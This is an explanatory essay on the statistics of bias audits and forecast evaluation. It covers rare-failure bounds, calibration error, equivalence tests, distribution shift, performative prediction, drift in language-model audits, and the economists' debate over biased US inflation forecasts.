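The law's metric can miss bias even in a large sample. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this misses differences elsewhere in the distribution and can underestimate bias. For example, if half of the women and half of the men score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00 for any number of applicants, even if 8% of the men and only 2% of the women reach the score needed for an interview.

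Enforcement has been weak. New York State's Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new data division. Better enforcement would give the public more complete audits, but an employer can comply fully with an audit too small to detect a serious bias.

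Even large audits produce uncertain verdicts when the result is close to the pass mark. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited models that predict income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission, using about 20,000 to 76,000 test records per task. In 17 of 60 pass-fail verdicts, the sampling interval contained the pass mark. They then repeated the audits with lower-precision computing set-ups of the kind companies use in deployment. Six of the 17 uncertain verdicts changed, and none of the other 43 did.

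### Rare failures

For behaviour that should almost never happen, testers often count failures and find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If a chat model passes 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a million daily conversations. The same test would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations about 90% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure.

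The bound assumes that the graders recognize every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, so testers who wrote the prompts themselves can't apply it directly to how often the behaviour occurs in real traffic.

### Cases that are not independent

All the formulas so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. But if the 1,000 prompts are ten versions of each of 100 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a scenario, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

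Correlation between patients' errors also increases the bias a check can miss. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients come from 20 wards with 50 patients each, and the errors of two patients from the same ward have a correlation of 0.05. This multiplies the variance of the average error by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients carry as much information as 290 independent ones. If the analysts ignore the correlation, an unbiased model will fail the 5% test about 29% of the time. If they allow for it, the false alarm rate returns to 5%, but the smallest bias they can detect with 80% power rises from 3.1 to 5.8 points.

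Economic forecasts have a similar problem. If a forecaster predicts each quarter how much the economy will grow over the next year, the forecasts overlap. One unexpected recession can then produce several large errors in a row, so 40 such forecasts contain far fewer than 40 independent errors.

Small samples can also make a good forecaster fail. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) showed that regression tests reject true hypotheses too often when the predictor changes slowly and responds to past surprises, as many economic forecasts do. Suppose inflation's distance from its long-run average is always 0.9 times the previous quarter's distance plus a random shock, and a forecaster who knows this makes the best possible prediction. The true slope in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression is 1. But the slope estimated from 40 quarters will average only about 0.9, because a short record makes inflation appear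 to return to its average faster than it really does. An analyst who relies on the usual critical values will therefore conclude too often that good forecasters exaggerate. The hospital's March test avoids this problem because one patient's return has no effect on the next patient's estimate.

### Calibration error in small samples

A perfectly calibrated model tested on the hospital's 1,000 patients would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.7 points by chance. This follows from the typical chance gap in a bin, which is about 0.8 × √(f(1 − f)/nₘ) for a stated probability f and nₘ cases. With 10,000 patients, the chance ECE falls to about 0.5 points. For a subgroup of 100, it rises to about 5 points, so small groups tend to look worse calibrated than large ones even when the model is equally well calibrated for both. Splitting each of the four bins into four smaller ones would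 double the chance ECE for the 1,000 patients to 3.4 points.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) calls the binned estimate notoriously unreliable because it changes with the choice of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that no estimator of the squared calibration error is uniformly consistent, so no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate for every possible model. When a model gives nearly every person a different probability, the observed frequency at any single probability comes from only one or two people, so the true rates could jump up and down between neighbouring probabilities undetected.

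Researchers can bound the calibration error if they assume such cases don't occur. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* assumes a limit on how much the true rate rises and falls in total as the stated probability changes, and derives an upper bound that holds for finite samples. This is more useful to a buyer than a test that fails to reject perfect calibration, because it limits how large the error can be.

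*V-ECE* (2026) instead uses a separately fitted correction to infer whether each prediction is too high or too low. Its estimate of the average absolute error is unbiased if the correction has every direction right, even if the sizes are wrong. A wrong direction biases the estimate most where the model is badly miscalibrated.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports a more encouraging result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its estimates from a few hundred images came close to the value computed from all 10,000 test images. But that value is also an estimate from the same source, so the agreement doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for new kinds of images.

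Tests of perfect calibration have the same trade-off between false alarms and power as other bias tests. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* develops one test that controls false alarms at any sample size and another that does so only in large samples. Tests of the first type are often conservative, so they are more likely to miss miscalibration.

### Making the auditor show that the bias is small

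A developer who wants to pass an ordinary bias test has a reason to collect less data. An equivalence test reverses that incentive. The auditor first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest bias that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the bias is at least that large in one direction or the other. The system passes only if the auditor can reject both possibilities, each at the 5% level. This means the 90% confidence interval for the bias must lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

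The hospital's average error was 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, so its 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.3 points. The model therefore passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of two, although the same data passed the ordinary test. The analysts must set the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to pass. The right margin depends on how the model is used. A two-point bias might barely change which patients the nurses phone but could ruin the budget of an insurer that sets prices from the same probabilities.

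If the true bias is zero, the sample needed for 80% power is

n ≈ 8.56 × σ²/Δ².

The hospital would need about 2,600 patients for a margin of two points and 10,500 for a margin of one. These are best-case numbers, and the requirement nearly triples if the true bias is half the margin. To show that two error rates near 10% differ by less than two points, an auditor would need about 3,850 people per group. Many of the groups in New York's audits could never reach that size, and the auditor would have to report that there isn't enough data to tell for those groups.

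Passing an equivalence test is stronger evidence against a bias of Δ than passing an ordinary test. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be zero or Δ, and an unbiased system passes the equivalence test 80% of the time. A system with a bias of Δ passes at most 5% of the time, so the chance of bias after a pass is at most 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. After a pass on an ordinary test with 80% power to detect Δ, the chance is about 17%.

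*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), written for auditors who can obtain only a limited number of a system's outputs, replaces the usual null hypothesis that the gap is exactly zero with one that uses a tolerance. Even with a tolerance, a system tested on a small sample will tend to pass if the null hypothesis is that the gap lies within it. The developer has a reason to collect more data only if the null hypothesis is that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

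## What happens to a passed check when conditions change?

A large enough test can show that a system's bias was small on the day of the test. The bias will stay small only if the system, its cases and the process behind the outcomes stay much the same.

### How a structural break produces bias

Suppose that daily arrivals at the hospital's emergency department follow

y = α + βx + ε,

where x is the number of flu cases that local doctors reported the day before and ε is noise that averages to zero. The analysts have found the true values, α = 80 and β = 0.5, so they forecast f = 80 + 0.5x. Their only errors are the noise, and the forecasts are unbiased. Then α and β move to α′ and β′, while the hospital goes on using the old formula. The error becomes

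e = y − f = (α′ − α) + (β′ − β)x + ε,

and averaging over days gives

bias = (α′ − α) + (β′ − β) × average x.

If the nearby clinic closes and five more patients a day come to the hospital, α rises to 85 and the forecasts are five too low on average. If each flu case brings 0.6 patients rather than 0.5, the bias depends on the season. It is 0.1 × 40 = 4 patients in a winter with 40 reported cases a day, but only half a patient in a summer with five, so an analyst who checked the formula in July would probably miss the problem.

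Changes in α and β can also cancel out. If α falls by 4 while β rises by 0.1, the winter bias is zero, even though the forecasts are two patients too low on days with 60 flu cases and two too high on days with 20. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression could still detect this break, because its slope rises from 1 to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

To watch for a break, the analysts could average the errors of the last w days. When k days have passed since the break, only k of those errors contain the new bias δ, so the expected average is δ × k/w. It reaches the 5% test's threshold of 1.96 × σ/√w after

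k = 1.96 × σ√w/δ days,

at which point the chance of detection is about even. The table uses a bias of five patients and errors with a standard deviation of 10.

| Window | Days until an even chance of detection | Smallest bias that a full window detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 20 | 5.6 patients |
| 100 days | 39 | 2.8 patients |
| 400 days | 78 | 1.4 patients |

Averaging only recent errors detects a new bias sooner but misses small biases. If an analyst instead averages every error since the start, a long good record delays the alarm. With 1,000 unbiased days on record, the analyst would wait about 132 days for an even chance of detecting the new bias. Testing every day also produces more false alarms, and the stricter threshold needed to prevent them adds to the delay.

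### Why testing for breaks is not enough

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance, measured by squared error. Testing whether α or β has changed may seem simpler than testing performance, but it therefore can't replace it.

A version of her examples needs only one formula. Let y be the difference between a day's arrivals and the normal number, and let x be the difference between the previous day's temperature and the normal one, with y = βx + ε. A forecaster ignores the weather and always predicts normal arrivals. The error is then the whole of y, so

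mean squared error = variance of ε + β² × variance of x.

With β = 1, a noise variance of 21 and a temperature variance of 4, the mean squared error is 25. If β doubles while the noise variance falls to 9, the error is still 9 + 4 × 4 = 25, so a break in β has left performance unchanged. If β stays at 1 but the temperature variance rises to 28, the mean squared error becomes 21 + 28 = 49, and the RMSE rises from 5 to 7 patients without any break in β.

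The forecasts are unbiased throughout because x and ε both average to zero, so the zero-mean-error test would not detect the loss of accuracy either. Rossi recommends evaluating the forecasts themselves over successive periods. Her test repeats a version of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression in rolling windows and compares the largest result with a critical value adjusted for the repetition. It can detect biases that cancel out over a full record, as they did in US inflation forecasts.

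### A new mix of cases

Machine-learning researchers call any difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the three usual types:

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but cases with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome as before. For example, the hospital discharges fewer frail patients once the flu season ends.
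- *Label shift*: the base rate changes, but people with the outcome have the same mix of inputs as before, and so do people without it.
- *Concept drift*: the chance of the outcome changes for cases with the same inputs. This happens at the hospital when a ward starts sending people home a day earlier, and in the arrivals formula when α or β moves.

Each type of shift affects different checks. As an example of covariate shift, suppose the readmission model's four stated probabilities are exactly right for every patient, and low-risk patients become more common in summer.

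| | March | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given 5%, 15%, 25% and 40% | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 600, 250, 100, 50 |
| Base rate | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Share of returning patients whom the nurses phone (true positive rate) | 58% | 40% |
| Share of other patients whom the nurses phone (false positive rate) | 25% | 12% |
| Share of phoned patients who would return | 30% | 30% |

The model is as well calibrated as before, but both error rates have changed. If only women's case mix had shifted, error rates would now differ between women and men.

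van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect this pattern. When a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, a new mix of patients usually means a new mix of causes. Calibration then holds, but discrimination, which is how well the model separates people with the outcome from people without it, usually changes. When a model infers a disease from its symptoms, a new mix of patients means a new base rate, and the reverse happens.

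The proof that calibration survives requires the model to be right for every combination of inputs. This is strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian. An ordinary calibration check can't establish it, because the check misses errors that cancel, as they did between surgical and other patients. The proof also requires that the new cases resemble some of the old ones, so it doesn't cover a kind of patient the hospital had never treated.

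To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models. As the theory implies, the change in discrimination at new sites varied about eight times as much for models that predict future illness as for diagnostic models. However, only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data included no usable measure of calibration. The theory also implies that if an auditor finds the same calibration and discrimination at a second site, the two sites probably had similar patients, so the second pass adds little evidence of robustness.

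### A new base rate

A hypothetical system flags people for investigation in two groups of 1,000. Each group has a base rate of 20%, and in both the system has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Then one group's base rate falls to 5%, while the distribution of the system's inputs stays the same among that group's true cases and among its other members.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
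|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 50 |
| True cases flagged (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Other people flagged (10%) | 80 | 95 |
| All people flagged | 240 | 135 |
| True cases among those flagged | 67% | 30% |

The error rates are still equal, so a check that compares them would pass. But a flagged person in either group used to have a two-in-three chance of being a true case, and in one group that chance is now less than one in three. If investigators treat all flags alike, most of the people they investigate in that group will be innocent.

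The same change affects other checks differently. The group's selection rate is now 13.5%, compared with 24% for the other group, a ratio of 0.56, well below the four-fifths benchmark. Accuracy for the group has risen slightly, from 88% to 89.5%, because the system is right more often about people who aren't true cases, and the group now has more of them. Calibration is now badly off. If the system gave a 67% chance to the people it flagged and 5.3% to the rest, and these figures were correct at first, its average prediction for this group is now 13.6%, while the true rate is 5%.

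Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out the general case. With π for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate,

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

share of flagged people who are true cases = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Under their assumption, a change in the base rate π doesn't affect TPR or FPR, so *equalized odds*, which requires groups to have equal error rates, still holds. *Demographic parity*, which requires the same share of each group to be flagged, and *predictive parity*, which requires flags to be equally reliable in every group, can stop holding. They also prove that a useful classifier can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after base rates change, unless the groups' base rates change in one exact proportion.

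If a group's new base rate is known, correcting its stated probabilities is simple. When the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, the odds of being a true case fall from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so analysts multiply the odds behind each stated probability by 0.053/0.25 = 0.21. A 67% chance has odds of 2 to 1, which become 0.42 to 1, or 30%. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rate from inputs, without waiting for outcomes, and then choose a new cut-off for each group. In one simulation, this reduced the gap between groups in the share flagged from 10.6 to 2.0 percentage points, but widened the gap in error rates, another measure of fairness, from about 3 points to 15.

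Their experiments create shifts that satisfy the assumption, so the results can't show how often it holds in practice. The assumption fails if a base rate falls because mild cases have become rarer. For example, a system might catch 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, which gives a true positive rate of 80% when severe and mild cases are equally common. If the mild cases disappear, the true positive rate rises to 90%. Reviews of medical tests find that error rates vary with how common the disease is, as van Amsterdam acknowledges.

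The base rate alone doesn't reveal which kind of shift has happened. It also fell at the hospital in summer, but there calibration held and the error rates changed. Monitoring software can be misleading too, since drift detectors that track a classifier's error rate can raise an alarm when only the base rate has changed, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). Real shifts are also often mixtures. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues studied two medical applications and found cases more complex than the literature often assumes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a method built for one type of shift can't fully correct a mixture.

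### Changes that the system causes

Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction can change the outcome, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment. The nurses' phone calls are an example. If the model's probabilities were exactly right and each call halves a patient's risk, 110 of 1,000 patients will return instead of the predicted 155. The calls therefore make the model fail the test, with an average error of −4.5 points, more than four standard errors from zero.

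Passing a check after release can therefore be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies settings where doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. It proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed no outcomes, so the model was useless for their decisions.

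They also describe how a harmful model can look good. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients, then decides to reserve it for those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. Suppose 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, while 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive either way. Withholding the treatment widens the gap between the two groups from 30 points to 50, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A calibration check would catch the change at first, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But if the centre refits the model to the new outcomes, it will predict 20% for them and pass the check.

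Checks for group bias have the same weakness. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, give an example in which a lender's model predicts who will become a homeowner. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. At first, 30% of low-income applicants in each of two groups get a loan, and the model's negative predictions (that they won't become homeowners) are right 55% of the time in both groups. If loan officers respond to the model by approving 90% of low-income applicants in one group, to help those who would otherwise not own a home, negative predictions for the same applicants in that group are right only 24% of the time.

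If the population stays the same, demographic parity still holds after such a change, because the share of each group receiving each prediction doesn't depend on outcomes. Equal error rates and equally reliable predictions may not hold. A change in base rates, by contrast, preserved equal error rates but broke demographic parity. An auditor therefore has to know which change is coming to choose a criterion that will last.

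Mishler and Dalmasso propose defining fairness by what would have happened without the intervention. The hospital could estimate this by not calling a few randomly chosen high-risk patients, but some of them might then return when a call would have prevented it. Testing a system only on the people it already serves isn't a safe substitute. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that, in the worst case, outcomes confirm the predictions among existing users but contradict them in the wider population.

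Decisions can also change the people who come back later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model a lender who gives fairness a weight from 0 to 1. Fairness here means lowering the rejection rate of the worse-off group. On past data, more weight on fairness always leaves the lender worse off. After release, however, borrowers return with higher credit scores if they repaid and lower ones if they defaulted.

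The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender broke even on people with an 83% chance of repaying. Repayment raised a score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and rejection lowered it by 50. For every fairness weight below about 0.19, some higher weight made the lender, the worse-off group or both better off without making either worse off. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the one for white applicants stayed the same. Some applicants just below the break-even point repaid and became better customers, and this gain outweighed the initial cost of accepting them.

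In another simulation, repayment didn't raise scores and only default lowered them. Accepting more Black applicants then improved the lender's accuracy in the next round, because it could correctly reject the many who had defaulted, while the group's average chance of repaying fell. Better accuracy after release doesn't prove that a system has helped anyone. Both results depend on assumed score changes and cover a single round of lending, so we can't tell from them how common either effect is.

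### Changes to the model or its instructions

Unlike the hospital, a company that rents a language model does not control it. The provider can retrain the model, revise its system prompt (the hidden instructions it is given), change its safety filters or route requests to another model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and found that none lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluations. DeepSeek, for instance, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions of its model from May 2024 onward.

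In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how such changes affect a bias audit. Language models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available to the auditor under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four-fifths of its original size. Every model tested, old or new, showed this preference. The original audit was therefore still right about the direction of the bias, but its estimate of the size was out of date.

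*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, which the provider can point at updated versions. Small differences between two dates may only be noise, though. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated their questions.

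Customers can also change a model's behaviour through their own instructions. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested models on economic advice in India, such as salary estimates, with and without a sentence asking for a fair and unbiased response. Adding the sentence reduced bias in many models but increased it in others. However, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that models' biases before and after adaptation with prompts had correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in one task, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in another. These results are compatible because a high correlation means that the pattern of biases persists, even if their size changes.

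### How quickly a pass loses its value

Persistence is the degree to which a bias present in one period is still present in the next. A simple model shows how it limits the value of a test. Assume that half of all systems have a bias of some given size and the others have none, and that every year each system has a probability s of switching from one state to the other. If p is the chance that a system is biased now, next year's chance is

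p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s,

so the distance between p and 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s each year. After t years,

chance of bias = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2s)^t.

After the system passed a test with 80% power, there was still a 17% chance that it was biased. The table shows how that chance changes under three switching rates, which are assumed rather than estimated from data.

| Assumed chance of switching each year | At the test | After one year | After three years |
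|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 21% | 26% |
| 20% | 17% | 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 17% | 43% | 50% |

Without any test, the chance of bias would be 50% throughout. At a switching rate of 20%, a three-year-old pass therefore lowers that chance by only seven points. A fail also becomes less informative, as the chance of bias after a fail drops from 94% to 60% over the same three years.

The equal switching rates are also an assumption. If unbiased systems become biased at 20% a year but biased ones recover at only 5%, the chance of bias three years after a pass is 54%, compared with 67% for an untested system.

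Collecting more data at the start helps little when systems change this often. Raising the test's power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more cases and lowers the chance of bias after a pass from 17% to 5%. But three years later, with equal switching rates of 20%, the chance is 40% instead of 43%. Repeating the original test in the third year and passing again would lower the chance from 43% to 14%.

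## Why did economists reverse their verdict on biased forecasts?

Economists have tested forecasts of US inflation for bias since at least 1970. Most of the early tests found bias, tests on longer records found none, and newer tests that allow for change over time have found bias again. The results differ mostly because the economists included different years and compared the forecasts with different official figures.

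### Why bias became important to economists

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed that people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Under this hypothesis of rational expectations, a forecast f is the average outcome y given everything the forecaster knows, or f = E[y | information]. It follows that E[y − f | information] = 0, so the errors must average to zero, and nothing the forecaster knew at the time, including the forecast itself, can help to predict them. A forecaster who knew that the errors averaged one point would add a point to the forecast.

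The hypothesis became central to macroeconomics in the 1970s, so a failed bias test mattered well beyond the forecasters being tested. Some economists denied that surveys could test the hypothesis at all. Morten Tabor, a participant in the current debate, writes in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) that Edward Prescott took this view, and that Victor Zarnowitz and Michael Lovell defended survey tests in the mid-1980s.

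Two surveys supplied most of the forecasts. Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist, began asking economists for their forecasts in 1946 and wrote two columns a year about the answers. In 1968 Zarnowitz and others started a quarterly survey, now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), whose participants mostly forecast for a living. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs both surveys today.

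### The early rejections

Stephen Turnovsky reported in 1970 that the Livingston forecasts of inflation were biased. Su and Su (1975) found bias in the SPF's inflation forecasts for 1968 to 1973, and Zarnowitz (1985) found it at every forecast horizon for 1968 to 1979. When Zarnowitz tested the participants individually, about 70% of the sets of inflation forecasts failed, compared with about 20% of those for output. In 1979 Douglas Pearce showed that a simple formula using only past inflation had beaten the Livingston economists between 1959 and 1975, with a mean squared error of 3.1 against their 4.6.

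By 1986 Lovell thought the evidence was strong enough to "suspend belief" in rational expectations. According to Croushore's *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts* (1998), many economists stopped paying attention to the surveys.

Some early tests used faulty data. Livingston had adjusted the economists' answers for news that came out before his column was published, and researchers used the adjusted figures until John Carlson recovered the originals in 1977. The forecasts also overlapped, because each covered 14 months and a new one came every six months.

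Correcting these faults didn't remove the bias. In 1981, Brown and Maital allowed for the overlap and found no significant bias, with a p-value of 0.195. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts are unbiased. Croushore repeated their test with the original answers and got a p-value of 0.005.

### More years, different result

Croushore then extended the tests to 1996. He also included the University of Michigan's survey, in which several hundred consumers say how much they expect prices to rise. He calculated all the p-values below with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

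| Survey and earlier test | Early years | p-value, early years | p-value, extended to 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston (Turnovsky) | 1954–64 | 0.044 | 0.109 |
| Livingston (Brown and Maital) | 1961–77 | 0.005 | 0.446 |
| Livingston (Bryan and Gavin) | 1956–79 | below 0.001 | 0.184 |
| SPF | 1968–83 | 0.036 | 0.867 |
| Michigan consumers | 1968–83 | 0.541 | 0.236 |

At the 5% level, the professional surveys all fail the bias test in the early years but pass over the longer period. For the SPF, the slope rose from 0.57 to 0.94, close to its target of 1. The consumers, who probably put the least effort into forecasting, pass in both periods.

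The errors of the 1970s were still there, but later errors in the opposite direction offset them. In that decade, oil prices jumped and inflation rose much further than the economists had expected. In the early 1980s, inflation fell further than they had expected, and in the 1990s they kept forecasting a rise that didn't come. Pearce's formula also lost its advantage. Its mean squared error from 1976 to 1996 was 4.5, compared with 3.7 for the Livingston survey.

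Croushore attributed the early rejections largely to the oil shocks. If he is right, a few large surprises account for many of the errors, and the forecasters of the 1970s may have been unlucky rather than biased. But bad luck doesn't explain everything, because in all three surveys one error helped to predict the next, even after Croushore separated the overlapping forecasts.

### The choice of years

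In 2010 Croushore again found no bias over a long sample, but the result changed with the first and last years he included. *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions* (Croushore 2012) examined this problem using the SPF's median forecasts of inflation and output growth over the coming year. Neither set of forecasts failed the zero-mean-error test over a sample from 1971 to 2008.

The forecasts passed, but they could still have been substantially biased. In the first official figures, output growth averaged 0.43 percentage points a year less than forecast (p = 0.16). These numbers imply a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the bias would have had to be about 0.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

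Croushore then worked out what a researcher would have concluded at each date from 1978 to 2008, using the record up to that point. The researcher would have found bias only in some samples ending in the early 1980s, when economists were testing rational expectations. The evidence of bias soon disappeared as the sample grew.

He also kept the end of the sample at 2008 and moved the start forward, as if the survey had begun later. Many of these samples failed, especially for inflation. Leaving out the 1970s removes many forecasts that were too low, so little remains to offset the later ones that were too high.

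The results varied widely across five-year and ten-year windows, which helps to explain why other economists disagreed. Hafer and Hein, for instance, found bias in the SPF's inflation forecasts for 1970 to 1974 but not for 1975 to 1979, 1980 to 1984 or the whole period. Some of the variation could be chance, since Croushore ran more than 100 tests and a false alarm in one window is likely to recur in the next, which contains almost the same data.

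### The choice of official figures

The second dimension in Croushore's title is the version of the data used to measure the outcome. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of output and prices, then revise it for years as they get better data and change their methods. If growth is first estimated at 1.5% and later revised to 2.5%, a forecast of 2% goes from half a point too high to half a point too low.

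Revisions to US data can be larger than typical forecast errors. Between the first release and the next annual revision, the four-quarter rate changed by up to about two percentage points for output growth and one point for inflation. Forecasts had an RMSE of 1.6 points for output growth and 0.9 for inflation.

Croushore compared the forecasts with four versions of the outcome:

- the first release;
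- the annual revision, usually published in July;
- the last figure before a major change in method;
- the figures available in July 2010.

The third version matters because a change in method can alter what the number measures. In 1996 the government changed how it adjusts output for prices and recalculated all its past figures, but someone forecasting growth in 1994 was trying to predict the old measure.

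Over the full sample, the average error for output growth was −0.43 points when measured against the first release but −0.14 against the July 2010 figures, so about two-thirds of the apparent bias came from the choice of figures.

No version of the inflation data was consistently the strictest test. Inflation forecasts failed bias tests least often against the first release when Croushore started his sample in 1971 and added later years, but most often against it when he ended the sample in 2008 and moved the start date later. He concluded that economists are unlikely to find any simple, lasting fact about whether these forecasts are biased.

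The hospital could have a similar problem if patients returned to other hospitals and those visits reached its records months later. An early check would count too few returns and make the model's estimates look too high, even if they were right.

### Biases that cancel over time

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same instability. If biases change sign, a longer sample can hide them, as happened with US inflation forecasts. According to Rossi, both the SPF and the Federal Reserve's staff forecast too little inflation between 1970 and 1980, then too much for two decades. Over the full sample, the Mincer–Zarnowitz test of forecasts two quarters ahead showed no sign of a problem, with p-values of 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the SPF. The rolling-window test she developed with Sekhposyan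 rejected both sets of forecasts.

Rossi and Sekhposyan report more evidence against the forecasts being rational than earlier studies had found. In a 2012 paper, Croushore applied an early version of their test and also rejected the rationality of the inflation forecasts, with both five-year and ten-year windows. The output forecasts failed only with five-year windows, so that result depends on which window the analyst chooses. A failure also shows only that the forecasts went wrong somewhere in the record, and the problem could have ended decades ago.

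Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025), whose work Tabor summarizes in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, found no bias in the European Central Bank's inflation projections as a whole. But when inflation was above 1.8%, the projections were too low by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on average at some horizons. They excluded the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, when almost every major central bank forecast far too little inflation.

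### Do forecast revisions predict errors?

Rational expectations also rule out errors that the forecaster could have predicted from recent news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested this with the change in the average forecast from one survey to the next:

error = ω + δ × (new forecast − previous forecast for the same period) + u.

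If forecasters use all the available information correctly, δ should be zero. A positive δ means the average forecast moves too little. For example, if forecasters raise their prediction from 3% to 4% and δ is 1, inflation will average 5% when ω is zero, so the revision covers only half of the necessary change. In general, a revision covers 1/(1 + δ) of the necessary change.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a significantly positive regression slope for inflation and presented it as a general fact about expectations. Roman Frydman and Tabor re-examined that finding in a 2025 working paper, which Tabor describes in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) ran the same kind of regression in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*. Both later studies used the Survey of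 Professional Forecasters (SPF).

| Forecasts | Years | Slope | Standard error | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1970–2019 | 1.01 | 0.46 | Hajdini and Kurmann |
| Inflation | 1970–1979 | 1.12 | 0.60 | Frydman and Tabor |
| Inflation | 1980–2019 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Frydman and Tabor |
| Inflation | 1983–2019 | 0.11 | 0.22 | Hajdini and Kurmann |
| Output growth | 1970–2019 | 0.72 | 0.23 | Hajdini and Kurmann |
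| Output growth | 1983–2019 | 0.51 | 0.30 | Hajdini and Kurmann |

For inflation, the strong result over the full period comes mostly from the 1970s. A 95% confidence interval for 1980 to 2019 runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a slope near 1 is very unlikely for those four decades. The 1970s estimate is much less certain, and it differs from the later slope by about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. The output slope fell much less, so the inflation result may not apply to other variables.

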